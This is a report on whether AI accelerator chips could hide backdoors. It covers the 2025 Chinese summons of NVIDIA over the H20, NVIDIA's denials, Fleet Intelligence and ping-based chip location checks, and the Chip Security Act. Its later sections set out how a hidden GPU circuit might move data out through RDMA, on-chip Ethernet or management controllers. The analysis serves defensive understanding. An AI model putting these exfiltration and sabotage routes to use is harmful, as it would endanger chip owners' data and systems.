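# Hardware backdoors in AI chips: whether they are technically plausible, and what firewalls and network isolation prove

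## What counts as a backdoor in an AI chip?

A hardware backdoor is a hidden function in a chip, its firmware or its circuit board that gives someone access or control the owner has not agreed to. An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models, mostly multiplying and adding huge arrays of numbers. The best-known kinds are the graphics processing unit (GPU) and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported that a Chinese regulator had summoned NVIDIA, the leading American designer of accelerators, over alleged backdoors in its chips, and that the company denied there were any.

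An accelerator handles nearly everything of value in an AI system. Its memory holds training data, customers' questions, the model's answers and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a full copy of the weights can run the model. Encryption keys may be stored in the chip or in the server around it. The owner also needs correct results and a machine that keeps running, which security engineers call availability. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue from their work at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States that AI has drawn attackers toward correctness and availability. Intruders traditionally wanted higher privileges, deeper access to the network and data to steal. With an AI system, they may settle for slowing it down, flooding its output with false alarms or making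 it less accurate.

### Backdoors, bugs and features

Security glossaries disagree on whether a backdoor has to be deliberate. The *backdoor* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, covers any undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system and does not mention purpose. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) includes unintentional flaws as well as mechanisms that the system's creator or an intruder installed. In 2020, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a US body on cyber strategy, limited the term to vulnerabilities that someone designed on purpose, in a definition that appears in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*.

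The narrower definition of a backdoor, which requires intent, suits the argument about AI chips better because the accusation is that somebody planted one. Complex chips routinely ship with flaws, so many accelerators probably already contain a backdoor under the widest definition, which includes accidental flaws.

*Backdoor* (Zdziarski, 2016) defines a backdoor as a mechanism that by design subverts the purposes its maker disclosed to the owner, is active without the owner's consent, and is controlled by someone the owner does not know about. A secret maintenance password in a router meets all three conditions. An ordinary software update service does not, even though it lets the maker put new code on the machine, because the maker has disclosed this and the owner has switched the service on. If a criminal breaks into the update service, Zdziarski calls it a compromised mechanism, not a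 backdoor.

Servers that hold accelerators usually have a management controller, a small separate computer on the board that lets an administrator restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely. It often has its own network port. This access would be very useful to a spy, but it is a feature because the manual describes it and the owner sets the passwords. If the controller also had an undocumented account for the maker's technicians, that account would be a backdoor. Shirey gives hidden accounts of this kind as an example and notes that the maker may not intend any harm.

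Optional telemetry, meaning measurements that a device reports to its maker, also counts as a feature. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced a monitoring service that customers install themselves and that reports GPU usage, configuration and errors to an outside cloud service. NVIDIA has since made it generally available as Fleet Intelligence, with an open-source software agent that reads data from the machine but cannot change its settings. The service can also estimate a chip's location from how long messages take to travel between the chip and NVIDIA's servers, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which relays a Reuters report. Ordinary software on a connected machine can therefore locate a chip without a secret circuit, but this service is not a backdoor because the owner chose to install it.

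Controls that the maker discloses but the owner cannot refuse are harder to classify. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into every accelerator, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, as an off-switch against theft, smuggling and dangerous misuse. That would be a kill switch, a function that disables a chip or cuts its performance against the owner's wishes. In Zdziarski's sense, it would be a backdoor if the data sheet omitted it, but not if the data sheet described it, since it would then subvert no disclosed purpose. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* condemns mandatory controls and secret ones together. Its historical example of a backdoor is the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip whose built-in government access was public knowledge. Debates about "backdoors" in AI chips are therefore sometimes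 about hidden circuits and sometimes about proposed laws.

### Why intent is hard to prove

*Backdoors*, by Thomas and Francillon, distinguishes a backdoor from a bug by what the developer intended. It models a device as a set of states with transitions between them, and compares four versions of that model: the device the developer intended, the device that exists, the device the user expects, and the device an analyst reconstructs by examining the real one. A backdoor is in the developer's version and in the real device, but the user does not expect it. An accidental vulnerability is in the real device, but the developer did not intend it. An analyst with enough time can work out what a device does, but can't tell from the device alone what the developer intended.

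Some mechanisms are still almost certainly deliberate. One D-Link router let in anyone whose browser identified itself with a particular string, a check nobody would write by mistake. Thomas and Francillon examined eleven real backdoors and found that all of them were explicit in this way. This is limited evidence about backdoors in general, because a backdoor that looked like a bug would probably have been recorded as one.

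A developer who leaves out a length check on purpose produces the same program as one who forgets it. Thomas and Francillon call the deliberate omission a deniable backdoor and argue that nobody can tell it from an accident on technical grounds. Records of changes to the code can help by showing where a backdoor was added and sometimes who wrote it. In 2003 such records exposed an attempt to plant one in the Linux operating system, though not the person behind it. Analysts can also compare successive versions and judge whether a change had a legitimate reason, but Thomas and Francillon do not count that judgment as proof.

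Telling a deliberate backdoor from a mistake is harder for the buyer of a chip than for the analyst of a program, because the companies that made the chip keep its design history. A circuit that compares incoming data with a long fixed number and then unlocks protected memory would be hard to explain as a mistake. It would be easier to explain a memory check that fails in one rare case, or a factory test port that somebody forgot to disable. The distinction may hardly matter for defense, since an attacker who discovers a mistake can exploit it just as well, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to accuse a company or a government.

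### Who could plant one

The vendor is the obvious suspect and has the most power, because it controls the design and the firmware and sends out updates long after the sale. A state can also compel a vendor to cooperate. Zdziarski recounts that in February 2016 the FBI sought a court order to make Apple help it bypass the security of Apple's own firmware in a terrorism investigation. That dispute was public, but outsiders would have much less evidence of a secret order to a chip designer.

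Other people can add a backdoor without the vendor's knowledge. A rogue employee or a supplier of design blocks, the ready-made circuitry that chip designers license, could alter the design. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) lists both as threats at the design stage, along with corrupted design software, but focuses on attacks after the design is finished. An attacker could tamper with the files on their way to the foundry, the factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, break into the foundry's file storage, or work there. The paper limits its attacker to swapping one standard building block of the layout for another from the same library. A fully malicious foundry could change almost anything in the silicon, and according to the paper, no practical defense exists against an attacker without limits.

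A backdoor can also be added after the chip leaves the factory. *SenTrojan* (2026), a paper on sensors, includes among possible attackers the assemblers and maintenance workers who could replace components, add small circuits or reroute connections on a circuit board. Their motive may be espionage, sabotage or money. The boards that carry accelerators can be tampered with in similar ways, including by anyone who handles the shipment. Someone who breaks into the server later cannot change the chip's circuitry but may be able to rewrite its firmware.

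Because so many parties could insert a backdoor, there is a limit to what any denial can establish. NVIDIA can speak with authority about what its own engineers meant to build, but it is less able to vouch for every supplier, factory worker and freight handler between the design and the customer's data center.

### Place, trigger, payload and way out

Thomas and Francillon argue that a backdoor needs all four of these parts to work: an input source, a trigger, a payload, and the privileged state that the payload leads to. For chips, it is convenient to treat the input source as part of the trigger and the privileged state as part of the payload, and to ask also where the backdoor is located.

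What a backdoor can reach depends on where it is. A circuit inside the accelerator can be close to the weights while the chip computes with them. A component on the board can tap only the lines that run to it. A backdoor can also be in firmware, which NIST describes as software that provides low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in the device's memory when the power is off. Firmware runs below the operating system, so reinstalling the operating system does not necessarily remove anything hidden there.

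The trigger is the condition that activates the backdoor. It may be an outside command, a pattern in the data, a count of operations or a date; Thomas and Francillon give the system clock as one possible input source. A rare trigger also makes the backdoor less likely to activate during testing. Some sabotage needs no separate trigger. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes a malicious supplier who makes the chip's multiply-and-add units age faster than they should, so that the chip passes its factory tests but ordinary use later causes errors.

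The payload is what the backdoor does once triggered, such as copying a key or halting the chip. Engineers call a backdoor a hardware trojan when its trigger and payload are a malicious change to the circuit itself. Researchers have published many hardware trojan designs.

Spying also requires a way to get the data out. The bandwidth needed depends on what the spy wants. At 1,000 bits per second, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes about a quarter of a second, while sending a model with a trillion one-byte weights takes about 250 years. The data could also leave without a network. Zdziarski counts software as accessible to an outsider even if it only stores information for later collection, and someone could collect that information from a chip that the owner sends back for repair.

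Data travels across a network in packets, short blocks that each carry a destination address. One definition in NIST's *firewall* entry describes a device or program that controls the flow of traffic between networks with different levels of security. Another describes a firewall that blocks unauthorized access "while permitting outward communication". A firewall of this kind would do little against a chip that sends data out. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. Shirey's definition adds that people still move data across the gap by hand, for example by carrying a disk from one computer to another.

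The common reply to the allegations is that a chip cannot send data through a firewall or off an unconnected machine. This argument applies to sending data out and to triggers that depend on a command from outside. It does not apply to a backdoor triggered by a date, a count, or a pattern in data that the owner loads, and it does not show whether the chip contains a hidden circuit.

### Spying, tracking, shutdown and sabotage

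The allegations about AI chips combine four claims, and these differ in what has to leave the machine.

| Claim | What the chip would do | What has to leave the machine | What could set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying | Copy weights, data or keys | The copied data | A command, a date, a count or a pattern in the data |
| Location tracking | Help someone work out where it is | A few bytes, or only a prompt reply | A query from outside or a timer |
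| Remote shutdown | Stop, or run slowly | Nothing | A command from outside |
| Sabotage | Give wrong results or wear out early | Nothing | A date, a count, a pattern in the data or ordinary use |

Shirey's glossary separates passive attacks, which learn from a system without affecting its resources, from active attacks, which alter the system or its operation. Spying and tracking are mainly passive, and the other two are active. Shutdown is remote only if the order comes from outside. A chip can also stop on a preset date without any order, with much the same result for its owner.

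Sabotage doesn't fit the word "backdoor" well. A chip that wears out early gives nobody access, and under Zdziarski's test a destructive mechanism that its maker can no longer control is not a backdoor. Public debate includes sabotage anyway, with some reason, because whoever planted the defect has made a decision about the machine that was the owner's to make. Sabotage may also be the hardest of the four to notice. Operators would notice a dead accelerator at once, but one that gets a single multiplication in a billion wrong could stay in service for months.

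## What has been alleged about AI chips, and what has been shown?

The best-known accusation concerns the H20, an accelerator that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market after the United States tightened its export rules in late 2023. It is slower than NVIDIA's leading chips. According to Notebookcheck, the US government banned its sale in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July. By the end of that month, Chinese officials were publicly asking whether the chip was safe.

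### The summons over the H20

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned NVIDIA. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives the notice in English. The CAC wrote that NVIDIA's chips had recently "been exposed for having serious security issues". It said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to include tracking and location features, and that US AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and required NVIDIA to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting material.

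The CAC did not name the experts, describe a test or point to any part of the chip. Its opening claim is also softer in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), an English report from China's state news agency, Xinhua, which says the chips "have been alleged" to pose serious risks.

The phrase about mature technology could mean that NVIDIA knows how to build a tracker or an off-switch, or that the H20 already contains one. Only the second would be a backdoor. The experts may have had in mind a Reuters report from May 2025, nearly three months earlier. In it, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who once worked as a particle physicist and designed chips, said that the technology to track chips after sale was readily available and that much of it was already built into NVIDIA's products. Independent technical experts whom Reuters interviewed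 agreed. If the CAC relied on this report, it relied on a claim that the chips have features a tracking system could use. Nobody in the report said the chips were secretly reporting to anyone. Foster also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which suggests he didn't think a working shutdown system was already in place.

One reader of *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), a post on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, asked why the CAC had cited AI experts instead of cybersecurity experts. The reader also asked how a shutdown order would reach a GPU that sits inside a computer and does not handle the networking. That is a fair question about commands from outside, but it does not apply to a chip that stops on a preset date.

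Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had published a broader warning on WeChat. According to Geopolitechs, the ministry wrote that some foreign chips, devices and software might contain backdoors planted during design or manufacture, and that makers could use special signals to turn on microphones or make the products collect data and send it back. It advised people in sensitive posts to use Chinese chips and operating systems, and recommended checking device logs and watching for abnormal traffic. Watching traffic would help only if a backdoor produced traffic that a defender could see.

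A summons is a mild step in Chinese law and does not normally count as a penalty. The CAC had not opened a formal cybersecurity review of NVIDIA. The American memory maker Micron failed such a review in May 2023, about seven weeks after it began, which led some operators of critical infrastructure to remove its products. Geopolitechs thought a similar review was possible for NVIDIA, particularly if Washington kept pushing for location checks.

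### The state-linked article and what followed

On August 10, 2025, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published an article on WeChat that called the H20 a security concern. Reuters' *China Knocks Nvidia H20 GPUs As Unsafe, Not Advanced* (2025) reported that the article also described the chip as neither technologically advanced nor environmentally friendly. The article concluded by telling buyers that "we certainly have the option not to buy it", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*.

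Notebookcheck summarizes the technical part of the argument as the claim that hardware backdoors could carry out functions such as remote shutdown. Engineers could plausibly build such a backdoor, as the off-switch proposal described earlier suggests, but showing that the H20 has one requires evidence that the circuit is present and that somebody outside can reach it. Notebookcheck mentions no teardown, test or recorded signal behind the claim, and suggests that the campaign may have been meant to steer buyers toward Chinese accelerators such as Huawei's Ascend line.

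Two days later, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. The notices are weak evidence about whether the chip contains a backdoor, because a government would send them if it had found one, merely suspected one, or wanted to help its own chip industry.

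China's later approval of NVIDIA purchases is just as ambiguous. In January 2026, Beijing cleared three of its largest technology companies to buy the H200, a more powerful NVIDIA chip, according to Reuters reporting relayed by the Washington Examiner. The approval suggests that Beijing may not believe NVIDIA's hardware is compromised. But Beijing was weighing its need for computing power against its wish to develop domestic chips, and a country can buy equipment it distrusts if it keeps it away from secrets.

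The CAC's notice included no evidence that others could check, such as packets that a server sent without any software telling it to, photographs of a circuit that isn't part of the design, or a set of steps that makes an H20 stop working.

### NVIDIA's denial and the Clipper Chip

On the day of the summons, an NVIDIA spokesperson wrote in an email to the *Southern Metropolis Daily*, quoted by Geopolitechs, that the company's chips have no backdoors and give no one a way to access or control them remotely. In a longer denial in August 2025, NVIDIA wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and compared building in a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case he decides the owner shouldn't be driving.

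Much of the August statement addressed US policymakers, some of whom had proposed mandatory controls. Its main historical example was the Clipper Chip, a National Security Agency initiative that gave the government access through key escrow, in which the authorities keep copies of the keys. According to NVIDIA, researchers found flaws that could have let malicious parties tamper with the system, and the mere existence of government access made users trust it less.

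Supporters of location checks reject the comparison with the Clipper Chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points out in *The Chip Security Act* that the Clipper Chip needed new hardware in each device and let officials read private communications. A location check can run in software and doesn't need to read what the chip is computing. The Clipper Chip's algorithms were also secret, whereas companies would run the location checks openly.

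The comparison works better against some proposals than others. A kill switch in every accelerator would give attackers a single mechanism to target if they wanted to disable a great many machines, which is close to the weakness NVIDIA describes. A program that answers timing messages gives an attacker much less to take over. The Action Fund also describes the program as controlled by the chip's owner, but an owner who must run it to keep buying chips has only limited control.

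NVIDIA's denial does little to show whether the H20 contains a backdoor, because a company under secret orders would word it much as an innocent company would. Its argument about the Clipper Chip concerns what governments should require, so it isn't evidence about the H20 either. NVIDIA writes that product security needs independent validation, but does not cite an outside examination of the H20.

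NVIDIA's denial establishes the company's official position but is only weak evidence about the chip. It still has some value because it is specific and public, so a single reproducible demonstration of undisclosed remote control would prove it false. That would badly hurt a company whose customers include hospitals, carmakers and air traffic systems.

### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA does offer remote monitoring software for its chips. In Fleet Intelligence, the service introduced earlier, a small program called an agent runs on each server and sends reports to a cloud service.

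NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes how a customer turns the service on. An administrator downloads and installs a software agent on the server, creates an enrollment token (a kind of password) and runs a command that allows the agent to contact NVIDIA. The server appears on the customer's dashboard one to five minutes later. From then on, the agent reports the usage, temperature and power draw of the processors, memory and disks, along with errors and installed software versions. NVIDIA keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period.

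According to NVIDIA, customers can check what the read-only agent collects by writing a sample of its output to their own disk or by reading its source code. They can't check the closed firmware or the silicon underneath the agent this way. On the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the service also offers attestation, a signed report from the chip about its identity and firmware. On the older Hopper generation, which includes the H20, it offers monitoring but not attestation.

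According to the user guide, location data comes from the customer, whose administrators sort machines into "compute zones" such as data centers, states or countries. A new machine is unassigned until someone places it in a zone. The guide describes no measurement that would catch a false entry. The delay-based estimate mentioned earlier depends less on what the customer enters, and The Decoder reported that it does not use GPS. In a December 2025 Reuters report carried by LexisNexis, NVIDIA described a "customer-installed software agent" for monitoring a fleet's health, integrity and inventory, and did not present it as a tracking device.

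That changed on November 30, 2026, when NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out computing power for AI) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the service already monitored more than 100,000 data center GPUs and that NVIDIA would also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool will verify which chips the providers have and where they are, for audits by the US Commerce Department.

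The new requirement weakens a distinction NVIDIA drew in August 2025, when it defended "optional software features, controlled by the user" as quite different from hardware backdoors. For a neocloud in Malaysia, the software is no longer optional in practice. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a Malaysian hub, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if that helped it win approval for shipments.

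A publicly announced requirement does not make Fleet Intelligence a backdoor in Zdziarski's sense. But the CAC's worry that American pressure would make NVIDIA's chips report their location now looks less far-fetched, because this has happened for some customers, openly and in software.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

No message can travel faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer limits how far away it can be. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes a method that uses "landmark servers", trusted machines in known locations. A landmark server sends the chip a short message, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

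Light covers about 200 km of optical fiber in a millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip may be much closer than this, because cables rarely run in a straight line, routers add delay, and the chip takes time to prepare its answer, all of which lengthen the round trip. Each measurement therefore gives a circle around the landmark server that the chip must be inside. Measuring from several servers narrows the possible location to the area where their circles overlap.

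Suppose an exporter has a license to ship chips to Malaysia, and a landmark server is in Kuala Lumpur. If a chip replies to the server within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in Beijing, about 4,300 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 43 milliseconds over fiber. If the reply takes 60 milliseconds, the chip could be in China or in Malaysia behind a slow connection, and an inspector would have to find out which.

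A smuggler cannot make a signal travel faster than light, and adding delay only makes the result more suspicious. A direct radio link would help the smuggler a little, because radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond. It would raise the cautious limit for a 10-millisecond reply from 1,000 km to 1,500 km.

Impersonation is a more serious threat. A smuggler could leave a computer in Malaysia to answer pings for a chip that has gone to China. To prevent this, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server includes a fresh random number in each ping so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance. This protection fails if the key leaves the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the key, and propose identifying each GPU by small quirks in its hardware instead. Their method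 re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

Estimates of precision vary with the placement of the servers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates about 50 miles (80 km). At that distance the round trip through fiber takes only 0.8 milliseconds, so a landmark server would have to be nearby and the network would have to add almost no delay. Determining which country a chip is in is easier, and that is usually what export officials need to know. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that the method is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify. It estimates that a purely software-based system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

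Such a system needs a working network connection, software that answers the pings and an operator who does not interfere with either, but it does not need a secret circuit. Engineers have demonstrated the method on NVIDIA's H100 chips, which shows that remote location checks are feasible but is not evidence that the H20 hides a tracker. An operator can defeat the check by blocking the pings, although a chip that stops answering may prompt an inspection.

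These tools are even weaker evidence that the chips can be shut down remotely. Measuring a delay does not let anyone control the chip, and the Fleet Intelligence agent only reads data. The public evidence for tracking is much stronger than the evidence for remote shutdown, although the CAC's notice treated the two as equally mature.

### Foster's account and the industry's objections

The chip industry has long questioned whether mandatory tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require checks on where exported AI chips are. The association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

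Foster, who cosponsors the bill, gave a different account in an interview with MIT Technology Review on November 12, 2026. He said that when he discussed the technical details with NVIDIA's representatives, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), he also said that they had put nothing in writing and that he had not asked why the company wasn't tracking its chips voluntarily. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

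Foster is a single witness with a stake in the outcome, and no document records the private conversations he describes. His account is still easy to believe, because NVIDIA had already confirmed to Reuters that its monitoring tool could indicate which country a chip was in. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes the company calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". Less than three weeks after the interview, NVIDIA announced its requirement for neoclouds.

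The association's objection may still partly hold. Locating a chip whose operator wants it found is much easier than locating thousands of chips held by smugglers, and trade groups have asked for validation at a global scale before any mandate. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that trade groups also warn that mandatory tracking would hurt American exporters and give Chinese competitors more of the world market. It is now hard to argue that tracking is infeasible in connected data centers run by cooperative companies, but whether it would work against determined smugglers remains an open question.

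Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that ping-based checks are more cost-effective than physical inspections, and that the best system would probably combine pings with a few inspections.

### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan proposed attaching a version of it to the annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data center AI chips sent abroad, and it lists four kinds of mechanism.

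| Mechanism | How it would work | Does the chip need a network connection? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site | No |
| Company attestation | A US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another approved entity confirms that it can account for every chip | No |
| Ping-based location check | A trusted landmark server times the reply, using secure software or firmware | Yes |
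| Other methods | Anything that Commerce accepts as showing, with significant confidence, that nobody has diverted the chip | Depends on the method |

"Attestation" in the second row means a company's periodic statement about its inventory, not a signed report from a chip.

The first two options matter for air-gapped sites, where a ping cannot reach the chip. Trade associations argued that the bill was unworkable because many data centers operate without an outside connection, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that those sites could use inspections or company statements. The argument depends on the assumption that isolation defeats a remote location check. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler who knows the date could hide the evidence before the inspector arrives.

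Huizenga's bill does not prohibit companies from building kill switches, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, writes that it "explicitly forbids" them. The bill provides only that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a device work only in certain places.) Another clause leaves the government's other enforcement powers as they were. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require licenses to operate advanced chips.

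Under a similar clause for hardware, the section would not direct the Secretary to mandate a location check that requires physical changes to the chip. This fits poorly with the theory that Washington is ordering secret tracking circuits. The section does allow checks in firmware, which is harder for an owner to inspect than an ordinary program. The checks would apply only to chips outside the United States, including those that American companies operate abroad.

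Commerce would have 210 days after the law took effect to report on suitable mechanisms, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to issue a final rule. It could then study stronger mechanisms and require them later. The rule might also require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when there are signs of tampering. Blocking a location check could therefore itself draw the government's attention to an exporter.

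As of December 4, 2026, the bill was close to passage but not yet law. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to include it in the final defense package, alongside two other measures on chip exports. People familiar with the negotiations told her that the three bills had changed little and that the text could be released within days. The package still had to pass Congress, which has approved a defense bill every year for the last half century.

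## How could an accelerator get data onto a network?

The location checks that Congress is considering depend on software that replies over the owner's network connection. A hidden circuit would have to reach that network without the owner's help, and most servers have several other devices between the accelerator and the network cable.

### From GPU memory to the internet

Suppose a server answers questions with a language model, and one byte of an answer is in the GPU's memory. To reach the user, the byte normally takes this path:

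1. The GPU's driver, the software through which the operating system controls the GPU, sets up a copy. The byte crosses PCIe, the fast links that join devices to the server's main processor (the CPU), and arrives in main memory. The GPU can write it there by direct memory access (DMA), without the CPU handling each byte.
2. The program that runs the service reads the byte from main memory, puts it into a reply and usually encrypts the reply.
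3. The operating system's protocol stack cuts the reply into packets. It adds sequence numbers, the network addresses of both machines and the hardware address of the next device on the path.
4. The network card reads the finished packets from main memory, also by DMA, and sends them down the cable.
5. Switches carry the packets across the data center. A router at the edge, usually with a firewall, forwards them to the internet.

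The GPU takes part only in the first step. *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2016) describes GPUs as controlled entirely by a CPU that runs the driver. In this arrangement the GPU never chooses where data goes, so many engineers find it implausible that a chip could "phone home".

PCIe lets a device start its own transfers. Software can map a region of main memory into a GPU program's address space, and the GPU then reads and writes that region directly. As Zhu and colleagues explain, the CPU's usual memory protection does not check these accesses. The driver checks the program's rights only when it creates the mapping.

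The same path can also carry commands in from outside. A command could arrive inside a user's question, which the server routinely copies to the GPU.

### The networks inside a cluster

A large AI system has several networks, and only some of them lead outside. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes the network layout of a SuperPOD, the company's standard cluster design, built from Rubin-generation servers. The table adds NVLink, the direct links between GPUs, to that layout.

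| Network | What it carries | Usual connection to the outside |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink | Data between GPUs in the same server or rack | None |
| Compute | Data between GPUs in different servers, over InfiniBand, a fast type of network for large computing clusters | None |
| Storage | Training data and saved models | None of its own |
| In-band | Software installation, user logins and ordinary traffic | The main uplink |
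| Out-of-band | Remote management of servers, switches and power equipment | A separate uplink for administrators |

The in-band network is the most likely way out. It connects the cluster to code repositories, data sources and NVIDIA's software registry. NVIDIA (2025) lists internet access among the network's purposes in its design for an earlier generation, the B300. The compute network, which is the busiest, normally leads only to other GPUs. A chip that leaked data there would need another device in the cluster to pass it on, such as a compromised server with a second connection.

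Some designs place another machine between the GPUs and the outside network. According to NVIDIA's *Networking*, a guide to its GB200 racks, the external network connects the head node, which manages the cluster, to the operator's own network "or to the Internet if allowed". The trays that hold the GPUs do not connect directly to that external network. Each tray has a spare Ethernet port, but the standard layout leaves it unconnected.

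These boundaries depend partly on configuration. NVIDIA describes the out-of-band network as physically and logically isolated, but the same design carries storage, in-band and out-of-band traffic as virtual networks over shared Ethernet equipment. Switch settings keep the traffic apart, so an administrator's mistake could join two networks without any change to the cabling.

The management controller, a small separate computer on the server board, connects to the out-of-band network. In the Rubin design, each server has two of these controllers, one for the server and one for its BlueField card, which is a network card with its own processor. The controllers' network ports work independently of the server's operating system, so monitoring software on the server may never detect their traffic.

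The controller also has a path to the accelerator. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's H100 by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, lists this path among the routes by which someone who controls the server could change GPU settings. A compromised controller might therefore pass on data from a compromised GPU. Such attacks also need a flaw or backdoor in the controller, unless it already forwards a measurement that the GPU can manipulate, such as temperature.

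### Accelerators with Ethernet on the chip

Many GPUs, including the PCIe cards in ordinary workstations, have no network interface, but some accelerators do.

Intel builds 24 Ethernet ports into each Gaudi 3 accelerator, each running at 200 gigabits per second. In Intel's reference design, 21 of the ports connect the accelerators within a server, and the other three link to the rest of the cluster. Together, those three could carry a terabyte in about 13 seconds.

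Microsoft's Maia 200 also has its network card on the chip. Microsoft's *Maia 200* describes a network that runs the company's own transport layer, which manages delivery between two endpoints, over standard Ethernet. TechInformed reports that this network can link 6,144 accelerators. ServeTheHome counts eight Ethernet lanes on each chip, divided among four separate network planes. Huawei's Ascend 910 and Tenstorrent's Wormhole also have built-in Ethernet.

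A hidden circuit in one of these chips could use the chip's own network hardware, which already has an address and builds valid packets. Its packets would not have to pass through the server's network card or main memory.

The data would still need a route to a receiver outside the cluster. These ports normally lead to other accelerators through the cluster's switches, and a receiver on the internet would not ordinarily have software for Microsoft's private transport protocol. Gaudi uses RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE), which moves data between two machines' memories over Ethernet. Packets in the current version of RoCE carry IP addresses, so a router could forward them if the owner has configured the network to allow it.

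### GPUs that operate the network card

Even a GPU without its own Ethernet can have a direct path to the network card. During training, GPUs in different servers exchange data constantly, and copying everything through main memory would slow them down. NVIDIA's GPUDirect RDMA lets the network card read and write GPU memory directly over PCIe. Outgoing data then moves from GPU memory through the network card to the switch, bypassing main memory and the operating system's protocol stack.

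In the basic version, the CPU still controls the transfer. It writes a short request for the card that specifies the data's location and length and which connection to use. It then starts the transfer by writing to a register on the card, called a doorbell.

With GPU-initiated networking, code on the GPU writes the request and rings the doorbell itself, which saves time when running a model requires many small messages. This builds on older capabilities. Zhu and colleagues noted that GPUs could access the control registers of other PCIe devices, and that GPUDirect RDMA let GPU programs communicate over a network without going through the CPU.

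A GPU can cause packets to leave a server without the operating system handling each message. Packet-capture tools on the server may miss this traffic, but the switch at the other end of the cable still counts it.

Software on the CPU normally creates each connection beforehand, decides which memory the card may use and sets the address of the other end. A circuit that took over one of these connections could send data to a machine the owner had already chosen, most likely another GPU server in the same cluster. To reach any other machine, it would have to create a new connection, which requires privileges and information that a GPU program does not usually have.

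### The protocol-stack argument

Suppose a designer hides a circuit in an ordinary PCIe GPU to send a 256-bit encryption key to a receiver abroad. The circuit needs the network addresses of its host server and a router, but it starts with neither, because they differ between customers and the operating system obtains them at startup. The designer can fix the destination address in the silicon, but then someone has to keep a receiver at that address for as long as the chips are in use.

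Next the circuit has to build a packet. It can't send the packet over the cable directly, so it must write it into main memory and add an entry to the network card's queue. The entry's format depends on the model of card, and the card's driver is using the same queue. If the circuit and the driver write to the same slot, packets go missing or the server crashes.

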